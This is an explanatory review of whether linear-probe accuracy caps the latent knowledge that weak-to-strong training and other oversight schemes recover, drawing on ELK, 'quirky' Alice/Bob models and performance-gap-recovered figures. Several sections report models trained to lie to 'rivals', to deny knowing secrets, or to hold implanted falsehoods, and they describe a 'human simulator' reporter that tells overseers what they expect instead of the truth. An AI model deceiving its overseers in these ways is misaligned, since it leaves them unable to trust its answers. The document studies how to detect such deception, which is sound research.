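# Linear probe accuracy as a ceiling for the knowledge that oversight and weak-to-strong training elicit

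## What is being compared, and why would a probe be taken as a ceiling?

A large language model is a neural network trained on a large amount of text to predict what comes next. Developers then train it further on labels or ratings from a supervisor so that it answers questions the way they want. The supervisor may be a person or another model, and both make mistakes. As models improve, the supervisor becomes less reliable than the model on more questions. The model may then hold information about the right answer, in its weights or in the intermediate numbers it computes, and still give the wrong one. Such information is called the model's latent knowledge, whether or not the model states it.

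One proposed measurement of how much latent knowledge a supervision method leaves unused relies on a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activity. It treats the probe's accuracy as the most that anyone could have got out of the model, and the shortfall is the difference between that and the accuracy of the model's own answers. It is hard to determine whether the probe's accuracy really is a ceiling.

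### Flawed labels and latent knowledge

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, trace the problem to the training objective. A model that learns by imitating people will reproduce their errors, and a model that learns to produce highly rated text may produce errors that the raters cannot detect. In both cases the model may be capable of giving the right answer. They therefore doubt that larger models alone will solve the problem.

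*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) named the problem, often shortened to ELK, and introduced its standard example. An AI system operates the locks and machinery of a vault that holds a diamond. One part of the system, the predictor, forecasts what the vault's camera will show after any sequence of actions. Some sequences would let a thief take the diamond and tamper with the camera so that the picture still looks fine. A predictor that forecasts this picture correctly must represent the tampering somewhere, because the tampering produces the picture. The owners therefore want to add a reporter, a second output that draws on the predictor's computation and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. They train the reporter on easy cases, where people are confident of the answer, and hope it will also answer honestly in hard ones.

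Two different reporters would pass this training. The first, which Christiano and colleagues call the direct translator, converts what the predictor represents into human terms. The second, the human simulator, answers with what a person would believe after seeing the video. The two agree on the easy cases, so the training data cannot distinguish them. When tampering is undetectable, the direct translator reports a theft, while the human simulator reports that the diamond is still there. And if the human labeller makes even one mistake, the simulator reproduces it and fits the data better than the direct translator does.

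Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, turned this worry into theorems. If the evaluator makes mistakes in a learnable pattern during training, then every agent that does as well as possible by the evaluator's standard, across all changes in its environment, is a simulator of the evaluator. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, a training strategy with no preference among equally capable agents may still produce the simulator. Feedback on behaviour alone therefore cannot guarantee an honest agent. The second theorem shows that training can produce a simulator in this case, but doesn't estimate how often it does.

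### Weak-to-strong training and debate

Real models do not copy their supervisors perfectly. As Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, remark, a strong student avoids some of a weak teacher's errors but not all of them. Measuring how many requires an experiment in which the experimenter knows the right answers and the supervisor does not. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, designed one at OpenAI. A small model takes the place of the fallible human, and a large model takes the place of the system that outstrips its overseers. The procedure has three steps:

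1. The experimenters fine-tune a small model on correct labels. This is the weak supervisor, and it then labels a fresh set of examples, with errors.
2. They fine-tune a large model, the student, on the supervisor's labels.
3. They fine-tune another copy of the large model on correct labels. Its accuracy is the fine-tuning ceiling.

Performance gap recovered, or PGR, places the student between the other two:

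PGR = (student − weak) / (ceiling − weak)

If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 70% and the ceiling 80%, the student has recovered half of the gap and the PGR is 0.5. A student that copied its supervisor on every question would have a PGR of 0, and one that matched the ceiling would have a PGR of 1. Later work, including *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), uses the same three steps and the same formula.

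Burns, Izmailov and colleagues say that the ceiling from the third step should correspond, intuitively, to "everything the strong model knows". This is a large assumption, because fine-tuning changes the model's weights, and training on correct labels may teach the model new things as well as bring out what it already knew. That is one reason to look for a reference point that leaves the weights unchanged.

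Weak-to-strong training is one oversight scheme, meaning a way to supervise a model with judges or labels weaker than the model itself. Another is debate, which *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) describes as two models arguing for opposite answers and a judge deciding between them from the transcript. The hope is that each debater will expose flaws in the other's case that a weak judge would have missed, but *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports uneven gains when the judges are weaker models.

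### How a linear probe works

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. After each layer there is an activation vector for every token, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers from which the later layers compute. Call one such vector h. To build a probe for correctness, an experimenter first collects questions with candidate answers and marks each candidate 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not. The experimenter then runs the model on each example, without changing its weights, and records h at a chosen layer and token, often the last token of the answer. The final step is to fit a weight vector w and a single number b so that

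p = sigmoid(w · h + b), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)),

comes out close to 1 for the correct candidates and close to 0 for the others. This is ordinary logistic regression. Geometrically, w picks out a direction in the space of activations, and the probe classifies an example by how far its activation lies along that direction. For a question with k options the experimenter fits k such directions at once, and the option with the highest score is the probe's answer.

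The probe is then tested on examples that were not used to fit it, because its accuracy on its own training data means very little. A linear classifier on vectors with 4,000 entries can in general reproduce any labelling of 4,000 examples, even a random one. Choosing the layer requires similar care. As is typical, *LUMOS* (2026) fits one probe per layer, chooses the best on a development set, and reports the result on a separate test set.

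Alain and Bengio (2016) introduced the method for image-recognition networks in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. They compared probes to thermometers because a probe takes a reading at one place in the network without changing the network. Each layer computes only from what it receives, so it cannot contain more information about the input than the layer before it. Yet their probes did better at deeper layers. Alain and Bengio's explanation is that the network rearranges information into a form that a simple classifier can use. A linear probe therefore measures how much information is available in that form, and a layer with a low score may still contain the information in another form.

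Many experiments report a probe's performance as AUROC instead of accuracy. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen true item gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting as half. An uninformative score gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Unlike accuracy, AUROC does not depend on the threshold used to separate true from false. Suppose two true statements score 0.9 and 0.8 and two false ones score 0.7 and 0.6. The ranking is perfect, so the AUROC is 1, but a classifier that calls everything above 0.5 true is right only half the time. In an experiment on logical deduction, *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) reports a probe with an AUROC of 0.964 and an accuracy of 89.8%. Subtracting an accuracy from an AUROC would be meaningless, so any comparison between a probe and a model has to use the same measure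 for both.

Some probes work on contrast pairs. Burns, Ye and colleagues take a question such as "Are cats mammals?" and form two texts, one ending with the answer "Yes" and the other with "No". The activations of the two texts differ both because the answer words differ and because one text is true and the other false. To suppress the first difference, which is not of interest, they average the activations of all the "Yes" texts and subtract that average from each of them, then do the same for the "No" texts. A supervised probe can take the two resulting vectors side by side as its input. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) likewise append each of the two possible answers to the prompt and read the activations at the answer token, so the probe can compare the model's activations for both answers.

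### The probe-output gap

With these pieces the comparison is short to state. Let A_probe be the accuracy of a probe trained on correct labels, and A_output the accuracy of the model's own answers to the same held-out questions. The probe-output gap is

G = A_probe − A_output

The idea that A_probe is a ceiling goes back at least to Burns, Ye and colleagues, who used that word. They mainly studied a probe that needs no labels, and they trained an ordinary logistic regression on correct labels to see how well such a probe could possibly do. Averaged over five models and ten datasets, the labelled probe reached 83.7% accuracy. The models' own answers, adjusted so that the two options came out equally often, reached 67.2%, which is 16.5 percentage points lower.

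Park, Pyun and Jo (2025) studied this gap directly in *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*. They trained a probe to pick the correct option on each of eleven benchmarks, compared its choices with the model's, and recorded how often the two agreed. The table below shows some of their results for one model, Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct. The probe column is the model's accuracy plus the gap.

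| Benchmark | Model's answers (%) | Probe (%) | Gap G (points) | Same option chosen (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 58.8 | 80.1 | +21.3 | 61.8 |
| BBQ-Age (stereotypes about age) | 83.2 | 92.5 | +9.3 | 84.0 |
| GSM8k (school mathematics) | 47.8 | 50.3 | +2.5 | 60.3 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 90.9 | 90.9 | 0.0 | 98.5 |
| PubMedQA (biomedical research) | 72.3 | 72.0 | −0.3 | 89.8 |

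The gap is large on questions with a tempting wrong answer and close to zero on plain tests of knowledge. Park and colleagues suspect that on the bias questions the model tends to pick a definite answer even when the correct option is that the text does not give enough information to answer.

The last column shows that on GSM8k the probe and the model choose different options on almost 40% of the questions, though their accuracies differ by only 2.5 points. G doesn't capture this disagreement because it equals the share of questions that only the probe gets right minus the share that only the model gets right. A small G may mean that the model gets right nearly every question the probe does, as seems to be the case on ARC-Challenge, or that the two get different questions wrong in similar numbers.

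For an oversight scheme, the natural step is to put A_probe in the place of the fine-tuning ceiling:

PGR_probe = (A_student − A_weak) / (A_probe − A_weak)

If A_output is the student's accuracy, the fraction of the range that the student fails to recover, 1 − PGR_probe, is G divided by (A_probe − A_weak). In the earlier example, with the supervisor at 60% and the student at 70%, a probe at 75% gives a PGR of 0.67 and a gap of 5 points, so the oversight looks fairly good. If the probe reaches 90% instead, the PGR falls to 0.33 and the gap grows to 20 points, so the oversight looks poor even though the student hasn't changed. Mallen and colleagues use a related formula in which the floor and ceiling are both AUROCs of probes, and the floor comes from a probe trained on systematically wrong labels. However, their formula scores probing methods, not what a model says under supervision.

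### The appeal of a probe, and two conditions

EleutherAI's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* describes the usual way to find out what a model has learned as some variation on "ask the model what it thinks". That works only if the model's answers are honest, which is in doubt. A probe doesn't depend on honest answers. A human simulator and a direct translator may give identical answers throughout training, but if the activations encode that the camera footage is false, a probe may detect this in either one. Villuri and colleagues add that training on human preferences acts on the answers people see and does not directly supervise the internal states.

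Information can be easy to read from a model's activations and missing from what the model says. Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, altered the internal computations of eight models and then asked each whether anything had changed. The models' reports were no better than guessing, with a pooled AUROC of about 0.5007. Linear probes on the activations of two of the models detected the same alterations with accuracies of 75.0% and 95.8%. These alterations were artificial disturbances, though, which are very different from facts about the world.

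There is also a mathematical reason to expect the probe to be at least as accurate as the model's own answer. Suppose that a model must answer YES or NO. As Villuri and colleagues explain, the answer then depends only on whether the answer margin m, the difference between the model's output scores for the two words, is positive or negative. That margin is a linear function of the final activation vector h, m = u · h, where u is a fixed direction in the model's weights. A linear probe on h may use any direction and any offset, including u with an offset of zero. The best linear classifier on h therefore cannot be less accurate than the model's own answer. A probe fitted to limited data may be slightly less accurate than the best one, which may fully explain the slightly negative figure for PubMedQA.

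This guarantee is narrower than the word "ceiling" suggests. It applies only to a model with its present weights answering at one token, not to the same model after further training or after it has written out its reasoning. It also doesn't show that the probe's extra accuracy over the model's answers comes from the model's knowledge.

It helps to write K for the accuracy that the model would reach if its answers made full use of what it knows. What one wants to measure is K − A_output. What one gets is

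G = (K − A_output) + (A_probe − K)

The second bracket is the probe's own error. It is zero only if two conditions hold: A_probe is not below K, and it is not above K.

The first is that the probe must detect at least as much as any training could elicit. A probe reads one layer, usually at one token, and finds only what a linear classifier can use. Training can change the model's computation, and Burns, Izmailov and colleagues found that fine-tuning on correct labels outscored a probe trained on the same kind of labels. If a better training method would elicit more than the probe detects, G is too small, the oversight scheme looks better than it is, and PGR_probe may even exceed 1.

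The second condition is that the probe must not score above what the model itself knows. A probe learns from correct labels, so it may learn things that the model never worked out. Alain and Bengio found that probes on the randomly initialised layers of an untrained digit-recognition network cut the error rate from 8% to 2%. The network knew nothing about digits, but its random layers had put the images into a form that helped the probe learn to classify them. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, objects more generally that a successful probe shows a correlation between activations and some property, but does not show whether the model uses that property in its predictions. When the second condition fails, G is too large because it counts knowledge the model never had as knowledge the oversight scheme failed to elicit.

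A suitable definition of knowledge avoids this condition. Villuri and colleagues say that a model knows something at a given layer to the degree that a linear observer can predict it from the activations there. Under that definition, a probe can hardly overstate what a model knows, except through estimation error. But the definition does not help someone judging an oversight scheme, because no improvement in oversight can elicit an answer that only the probe's training supplied.

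The two conditions can also fail together. A probe may miss some facts that the model represents non-linearly and learn others from its own training labels. If the two errors are about equal, A_probe will be close to K, and G will look accurate even though the probe and the model's knowledge disagree on many individual questions.

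## Has a probe recovered knowledge that a model was known to have and did not state?

K is the accuracy a model would reach if its answers made full use of what it knows. Testing whether a probe's accuracy matches K requires a model whose K is known. Ordinary models are unsuitable because a wrong answer doesn't reveal whether the model knows the right one. Mallen and colleagues therefore built "quirky" language models, which answer the same question correctly in one context and wrongly in another. These models are the best evidence that a probe's accuracy can be compared with K.

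### Alice and Bob

The experiment uses 12 datasets of two-option questions. Each question has two labels, the correct answer and the answer given by a simple rule that is often wrong. In the addition dataset the model reads a completed sum and must call it true or false. The wrong rule accepts a sum only if its result equals the true total with the first digit raised by one:

| Sum in the prompt | Correct label | Label from the wrong rule |
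|---|---|---|
| 34 + 25 = 59 | True | False |
| 34 + 25 = 69 | False | True |
| 34 + 25 = 52 | False | False |

Four other arithmetic datasets use the same rule. The remaining seven are about facts or short texts, and their rules resemble mistakes that a careless person might make. Under the capitals rule, for example, a city counts as the capital of its region if it is the largest city there.

Mallen and colleagues fine-tuned each model on both sets of labels at once. The label was correct when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and came from the wrong rule when it contained "Bob". They fine-tuned eight base models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, separately on each of the 12 datasets, which produced 96 quirky models. They used LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small correction to them.

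A model that answers correctly when the prompt names Alice must have the necessary information in its weights, but it may not compute the correct answer when the prompt names Bob. Before running the experiments, Mallen and colleagues considered that the model might represent each character's answers only in that character's contexts. In that case, a probe could not recover the correct answer while the model was answering as Bob.

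### Moving a probe from Alice to Bob

They trained several kinds of linear probe on Alice's contexts and tested them on Bob's. One was ordinary logistic regression. Another, difference-in-means, uses the average activation of the true examples minus that of the false ones as the probe's direction. A third, linear discriminant analysis, also accounts for how the activations vary around those averages. They also tested versions of logistic regression and difference-in-means that used contrast pairs, and two other methods that needed no labels for training.

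In Alice's contexts, the correct answer is also the answer the model is about to give, so a probe trained there might learn to read either one. Bob's contexts separate the two possibilities, because on questions where Alice and Bob disagree, a probe that reads the truth would have an AUROC near 1 and a probe that reads the model's output would have one near 0. Probes from the middle layers mostly followed the truth, but those from later layers sometimes followed the model's output.

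The choice of layer therefore matters a great deal, and it has to be made without looking at Bob's contexts, since an overseer would have no labels there. Mallen and colleagues take the earliest layer l that satisfies

AUROC(l) − 0.5 ≥ 0.95 × (AUROC_max − 0.5),

where both AUROCs come from held-out examples of the kind used to train the probe, and AUROC_max is the best of any layer. If the best layer reaches 0.90, the rule selects the first layer with at least 0.88. This favours layers where the answer is already readable but the model has not yet turned it into an output.

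In a second, harder transfer test, the experimenters ranked the questions by difficulty (for addition, by the size of the smaller number), trained probes on the easiest quarter in Alice's contexts, and tested them on the hardest quarter in Bob's. This imitates the position of an overseer who can check only easy questions, which the model answers truthfully, but needs answers to hard ones, on which the model may not tell the truth.

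Chance is too weak a baseline for these transfers. Mallen and colleagues also drew ten million probes with random directions and reversed any that scored below 0.5 on Alice's easy questions. Choosing the sign provides very little supervision, but it was enough for some random probes to reach a respectable AUROC on Bob's hard questions. Directions that followed the truth in both contexts were fairly common, as were directions that followed the model's output. A probe can therefore transfer well without having found one special place where the model stores the truth.

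### PGR with a probe at each end

To score the transfers, Mallen and colleagues adapted the performance gap recovered from weak-to-strong training:

PGR = (AUROC_transfer − AUROC_floor) / (AUROC_ceiling − AUROC_floor)

The ceiling is the AUROC of a probe trained on correct labels in Alice's contexts, and the floor is the AUROC of a probe trained on Bob's labels in Bob's contexts. Both probes read the final layer, and all three AUROCs measure agreement with the truth. The floor and ceiling come from probes rather than the model's own answers because some models had not fully learned to treat the two names differently, though the two choices gave similar results.

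| Supervised probe | PGR, Alice to Bob | PGR, Alice's easy to Bob's hard questions |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on contrast pairs | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| Difference-in-means on contrast pairs | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Logistic regression | 0.81 | 0.68 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 0.73 | 0.60 |

The best probe recovered 89% of the gap between truthful and untruthful contexts, and 75% when the questions were also harder than any in its training data. In the harder test its AUROC was 0.79, between a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87. It was trained without labelled examples from contexts in which the model was wrong.

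A more important result for the probe-output gap comes from the probe ceiling described earlier. That probe is fitted on correct labels from the same kind of questions and contexts on which the model is tested, so it does not have to transfer. Mallen and colleagues trained such a probe in Bob's contexts, and it reached an AUROC of 0.862 on the hard questions, compared with 0.867 for the equivalent probe in Alice's contexts. If the Alice figure stands for K and the floor of 0.53 stands for the model's output as Bob, the true shortfall is about 0.337 and the measured gap is about 0.332, so the probe understates the shortfall by only about 0.005.

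This is the closest the metric has to a direct validation, but it is less general than it looks, for two reasons. The figure of 0.867 is itself a probe's score, though this matters little because the models' own answers gave similar results. The more serious problem is that fine-tuning gave every model correct labels for Alice. This trained the models to work out the truth of exactly these questions, which may be why a linear probe could recover the truth so easily under either name. A model trained only on a weak judge's labels would not have had this training.

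### When the floor and ceiling nearly meet

The averages hide large differences between datasets. The table gives the harder transfer for the best probe.

| Dataset | Floor AUROC | Ceiling AUROC | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of reviews | 0.69 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| Hemisphere of a city | 0.53 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Squaring | 0.26 | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| Capitals | 0.89 | 0.93 | −1.03 |
| Authors of books | 0.64 | 0.64 | −2.76 |

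The negative values exaggerate how poorly the probe did, because the floor and ceiling are so close together. On capitals they are 0.04 apart, so a change of 0.01 in the probe's AUROC moves the PGR by 0.25, and a PGR of −1.03 corresponds to a respectable AUROC of about 0.85. On authors the floor and ceiling are equal to two decimal places, and dividing by the tiny difference can produce almost any number. Other probes scored 5.38 and −19.47 on the same dataset.

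Mallen and colleagues explain that the models had trouble learning the wrong labels for these two datasets, so they gave few untruthful answers on which to test a probe. A later experiment supports this explanation. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B on modified versions of the datasets, and neither model learned to answer differently for the two kinds of name on the authors dataset. Mallen and colleagues average the AUROCs before computing the ratio, which stabilises the overall PGR but not the PGR of one model on one dataset.

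A floor well below 0.5 distorts PGR differently, by inflating it. On squaring, Bob's rule is wrong so consistently that the floor is 0.26. A score unrelated to the truth, which has an AUROC of 0.5, would still have a PGR of (0.50 − 0.26) / (0.82 − 0.26) = 0.43. The best probe's PGR of 0.75 corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.68, which is better than chance but much less impressive than "three quarters of the gap" suggests. PGR is hard to interpret without the floor, the ceiling and the raw score.

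### A keyword and a light touch

A single word in the prompt triggers Bob's errors, and the same training run rewards correct answers whenever that word is absent. The model therefore has to keep its knowledge to answer as Alice. If a weak judge supervised the training instead, it would approve the same kinds of mistake throughout, and nothing would require the model to keep the knowledge they contradict.

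Mallen and colleagues varied some of these conditions. When they fine-tuned all the weights instead of using LoRA, the best probe's PGR on the harder transfer fell from 0.76 to 0.69 (without the largest model, which they left out because of the cost). When they replaced the fixed question format with a mixture of at least ten formats for one model, Mistral 7B, the best probe's PGR fell from 0.87 to 0.83, but the average over all the probing methods fell from 0.63 to 0.41. Supervised probes thus held up fairly well under heavier training and more varied prompts. The keyword remained in every version, and Mallen and colleagues called for tests in which the prompt gives no obvious sign of whether the label is reliable.

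Besides truth probes, Mallen and colleagues tested anomaly detectors, which learn what the activations look like in Alice's easy contexts and flag anything unusual. Johnston and colleagues suspected that these detectors were partly recognising the two fixed names. They replaced each name with a set of 16 and tested on names the detectors had not seen, and detection became harder on nearly every dataset. This does not directly undermine the truth probes, because a name that is the same in every training example cannot help a probe tell true from false. But it does show that an artificial trigger can make a method that reads activations look more effective than it is.

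### Lying learned from rewards

In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) trained models to lie about a secret bit, 0 or 1, contained in the prompt. The models were rewarded for giving the true value to a speaker who claimed to be an ally and the false value to one who claimed to be a rival. After training, one model, Gemma-2-9B, gave the false answer on every rival trial. A probe fitted to the final layer on ally trials alone had an AUROC of 0.006 on rival trials, averaged over three training runs. A probe fitted on both kinds of trial had an AUROC of 1.000 on the same activations.

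The first number, an AUROC of 0.006 for the truth, is equivalent to 0.994 for the prescribed lie, so, as Jayabahu shows, it isn't evidence that the model had lost or hidden the truth. On ally trials, the true bit and the answer that the task calls for are identical, so the probe may learn either. On rival trials they are opposites, so the probe's AUROCs for the two must add up to 1. The Alice-to-Bob transfer has the same ambiguity, and in both cases the result depends on the layer's depth. Here, the probe fitted only on ally trials also reached 1.000 at earlier layers.

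The probe ceiling uses correct labels from the contexts where the model errs, so the relevant figure is the 1.000, and rewarding the model for lying did not lower it. But the prompt stated the answer, so the probe may have read a retained copy. Jayabahu also tried a version in which the model had to infer the bit by comparing two quantities. A probe fitted on both kinds of trial still reached 1.000 in the deeper layers of a Gemma model instructed to deceive rivals. However, no model lied reliably in this version, and three attempts to train one to do so with rewards failed. Jayabahu therefore did not test the most important case, in which a model works out the truth for itself and has learned to state the opposite.

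### Errors without a keyword

Other experiments have taught models falsehoods more thoroughly. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) implanted false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, such as that cakes should bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. In one condition they used only a persuasive system prompt, which leaves the weights unchanged. The prompted model often abandoned the false claim when a second model argued against it, so it still had access to the truth. Yet a probe trained on general-knowledge questions classified most of the false claims as true and the corresponding correct claims as false. The probe clearly missed knowledge that the model had, though one trained on labels for the implanted facts might have done better.

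In another condition they fine-tuned the model on 40,000 synthetic documents that described a world in which the false fact was true. The probe gave similar readings, but the model usually defended the claim when challenged. Slocum and colleagues then searched more aggressively in a smaller model. They fitted probes on many implanted and ordinary facts at once and tested each probe on a fact left out of its fitting. These probes identified most of the implanted falsehoods, but not the most plausible ones. They add that even if a probe separates implanted falsehoods from ordinary facts, the model may not disbelieve the falsehoods, since the synthetic documents may have left some other trace in the activations.

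Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026), in *Knowingly Wrong*, came closer to the situation of a model under a bad supervisor. They fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on wrong answers about arithmetic, trivia, cooking and sports, with no keyword and no correct answers mixed in. They sorted the answers into five levels of wrongness and trained a separate model on each. The models then gave wrong answers to new questions in the same subjects. The worse the training answers had been, the less a general truthfulness probe could distinguish answers of that kind from correct ones. However, when the models had to choose between written options, their output probabilities still favoured the correct answer. In this experiment, the probe missed knowledge that a different way of asking could still elicit. The probe was not fitted on correct answers to the same questions, and one that was might have detected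 this knowledge.

Villegas-Suarez and colleagues also trained models on altered versions of single facts from the news, using two kinds of data. The first came from prompts that told a model to assert the false version, and the second from prompts that described a coherent world in which the false version was true. Every model trained on the first kind stated the falsehood, but the probe often still ranked the true version higher. After training on the second kind, most models' activations favoured the falsehood. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues treat this as a difference in what the models believe. The same wrong answer can therefore come with a large probe-output gap or almost none, depending on how the supervision presented the error. A small gap could mean that training overwrote the knowledge rather than that the supervision elicited it.

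*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) describes three families of models that use a piece of information, such as the user's gender, but deny knowing it. Methods that read the models' internal states helped an auditor guess the secret. The most effective methods, which needed no internal access, supplied the opening words of the model's reply and let the model continue. The internal methods were not linear probes trained on correct labels, so the paper does not directly test the probe ceiling, but its results are a reason not to assume that activations always reveal more than outputs do.

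Models also make errors they were not trained to make. *Legible Failures* (2026) tested models on recalling the right one of eight obligations given in the prompt, and measured how often a linear probe found the right one when the model had named a wrong one. The median over 14 models was 29%, and the highest was 65%. Guessing would give 12.5%, or 14.3% with the model's own wrong choice ruled out. The probes clearly recovered some information, and they generally recovered more from models that were better at the task. But in the median model they failed on about 71% of the errors, and without a separate condition showing that the model knew the answer, there is no way to tell how many of the missed answers it had worked out and how many it had never found.

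## Can training elicit more than a linear probe recovers?

Linear probe accuracy is a ceiling on what can be elicited when the model's weights stay fixed and it answers with a single token. Weak-to-strong training changes the weights, so the trained model can outperform the probe. In the best-known experiment comparing fine-tuning with linear probing, fine-tuning won by ten percentage points when both used correct labels.

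### How far the frozen-model proof reaches

The proof for a frozen model uses the fact that the answer margin is a linear function of the final activation vector h. The best linear classifier on h is therefore at least as accurate as the model's answer. The argument extends to k options, because the model's answer is then the option with the highest of k linear scores, and a probe can use the same rule.

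However, a probe fitted with a few hundred labels and several thousand entries in h may be much less accurate than the best linear classifier. Even unlimited labels don't guarantee finding the best one, because logistic regression minimises a smooth penalty on its probabilities rather than the number of wrong answers. The proof also doesn't apply to a probe on an earlier layer, because later layers may use non-linear steps to compute an answer that no linear classifier could recover from the earlier activations.

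The proof also doesn't cover a model that reasons in writing before it answers. Each token the model writes becomes input for the next, so the vector it answers from reflects more computation than the vector at the end of the question. A probe on the earlier vector limits only the answer the model would have given immediately. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli found that extended reasoning could match a probe.

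Fine-tuning changes the function that produces h, and here there is an inequality in the other direction. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues replaced the output matrix of their models with a linear layer of two outputs, whose starting weights were the rows for the tokens "0" and "1". Before the first training step, such a model gives the same answers as the original model choosing between those two tokens. If training then adjusted only the new layer, the result would be a linear probe on the final activations. Training that adjusts every layer can reach any classifier that this probe can reach, and many more. So for the best classifier of each kind,

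frozen answer ≤ linear probe on final activations ≤ fine-tuned model.

In principle, then, the frozen model's answers can be no more accurate than the probe, and training could achieve at least the probe's accuracy. In practice, fine-tuning adjusts very many weights on limited data and may overfit where a probe does not, so only an experiment can show which of the two scores higher.

### Ten points above the probe

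Burns and colleagues ran that experiment in 2023 on models from the GPT-4 family. They averaged test accuracy over a subset of their 22 language tasks, all binary classifications where guessing gives 50% accuracy.

| Procedure | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Linear probe on the base model, correct labels | 72% |
| Fine-tuning on weak labels, then a linear probe on correct labels | 78% |
| Fine-tuning on correct labels | 82% |

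The comparison is old and its models are far behind current ones, but it is still the most direct test of the probe ceiling in a weak-to-strong experiment. If the strong model can reach 82% accuracy, a probe ceiling of 72% underestimates it by ten points.

Burns and colleagues used only weak labels in two more procedures, a probe on the base model and the fine-tuning that produces the ordinary student. They plot these accuracies but don't state them in the text. They say that both procedures did worse than their counterparts with correct labels, and that the 78% result was noticeably better than the ordinary student's. The student therefore scored below 78%, but we can't tell from these statements whether it beat the 72% probe.

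In Burns and colleagues' main results on language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the performance gap when a GPT-2-level model supervised it. A student that recovered half the gap here would score halfway between its supervisor and 82%, which beats the probe's 72% whenever the supervisor scores above 62%. They also tried an extra training term that rewards the student for confident answers, even ones that contradict the supervisor. With it, GPT-4 typically recovered nearly 80% of the gap. A student that did the same here would beat the probe under any supervisor better than chance. This rough estimate combines results from different tasks and models, so it shows only that a student trained on flawed labels could plausibly overtake a probe trained on correct ones. The probe-output gap would then be negative, so it could not be the amount of knowledge the student left out of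 its answers.

Even when the student stays below the probe, the choice of ceiling has a large effect on the score. Dividing one version of PGR by the other cancels the student's accuracy:

PGR_probe / PGR = (A_fine-tuned − A_weak) / (A_probe − A_weak)

With ceilings of 82% and 72%, a supervisor at 62% makes this ratio 20/10, or 2, so a student that recovered half of the gap by the usual measure appears to have recovered all of it. A supervisor at 67% makes the ratio 3. The probe version of the score therefore favors better supervisors, and it has no sensible value once a supervisor reaches 72%.

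The probe ceiling depends on whether one reads the model before or after fine-tuning. The 72% and 78% probes both had correct labels, but the 78% probe used activations from a model already fine-tuned on partly wrong labels. That fine-tuning had rearranged the activations so that a linear classifier could find the right answers more easily. The six-point gain closed most of the ten-point gap between the original probe and the fine-tuning ceiling. Burns and colleagues relate the result to earlier work on misleading cues, in which models fine-tuned on biased labels gave biased answers but represented the intended concept linearly.

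### Why the probe fell short

Burns and colleagues probed only the final activations, immediately before the output layer, and concluded that the best solution to most of the tasks was not completely linear there. Probing earlier layers might have reduced the ten-point shortfall, since in the quirky models the probes on the middle layers followed the truth most reliably.

A small example shows how information can be present in a vector and still defeat every linear classifier. Cheng and Lippl (2026), in *A mathematical theory of balancing relational generalization and memorization*, study models that see two items and must say which ranks higher. Suppose the activation vector represents the first item in one part and the second item in another. A linear readout then amounts to giving each item a number, r, and choosing the item with the larger number. Now let the correct answers include a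 loop: C beats D, D beats E, and E beats C. No three numbers satisfy

r_C > r_D, r_D > r_E and r_E > r_C,

so the readout must get at least one pair wrong, however many labels it has. The vector contains everything needed to answer, because it identifies both items. What it lacks is a feature for the particular pair. A network with such features can learn the exception, and fine-tuning could in principle build them.

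Fine-tuning on correct labels may also have taught the model something new. If so, K, the accuracy that the model's own knowledge supports, is below 82%, and the probe was nearer to it than the comparison suggests. Burns and colleagues offer some evidence that their ceiling, the accuracy of models trained on correct labels, isn't a fixed measure of what the model knew at the start either. In a separate task, predicting which of two chatbot replies people prefer, they first trained models on the text of the conversations without preference labels. This improved both the weakly supervised students and the models trained on correct labels.

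How much a model learns from fine-tuning depends on the task. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) examines a task with almost nothing to infer: learning the identifier codes of terms from the Gene Ontology, a standard vocabulary for describing genes. After fine-tuning on some of the terms, the model gave the right code for only 5.8% of the terms it had not seen in training. Before fine-tuning, it had produced the right code at least once for 40 of these unseen terms when its answers were sampled with a lot of randomness, and those 40 accounted for most of the later success. Improvement on the other 338 was negligible. On arbitrary facts like these, a gain on unseen questions is good evidence of elicitation. The tasks in the GPT-4 experiment included sentiment, grammar and ethical judgement, where a model can learn a general rule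 from its training examples, so part of the ten-point gain may well be new learning.

### When the supervisor and the student are both probes

Weak-to-strong training can work without changing the student network's weights. Burns and colleagues tested this by freezing both models and training only a linear classifier, or probe, on each. The small model's probe learned from correct labels, then labelled new examples to train the large model's probe. As with fine-tuning, students generally outperformed their supervisors. Fine-tuning gave better results overall, but probes were so much faster to train that the team used them to try out new methods, including the confidence term. Training a probe first and then fine-tuning every layer did no better than ordinary fine-tuning.

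They also did this with images. The supervisor was AlexNet, an early image classifier, and the students were linear probes on two newer networks that had learned stronger image representations without labels. Each probe learned from 40,000 images.

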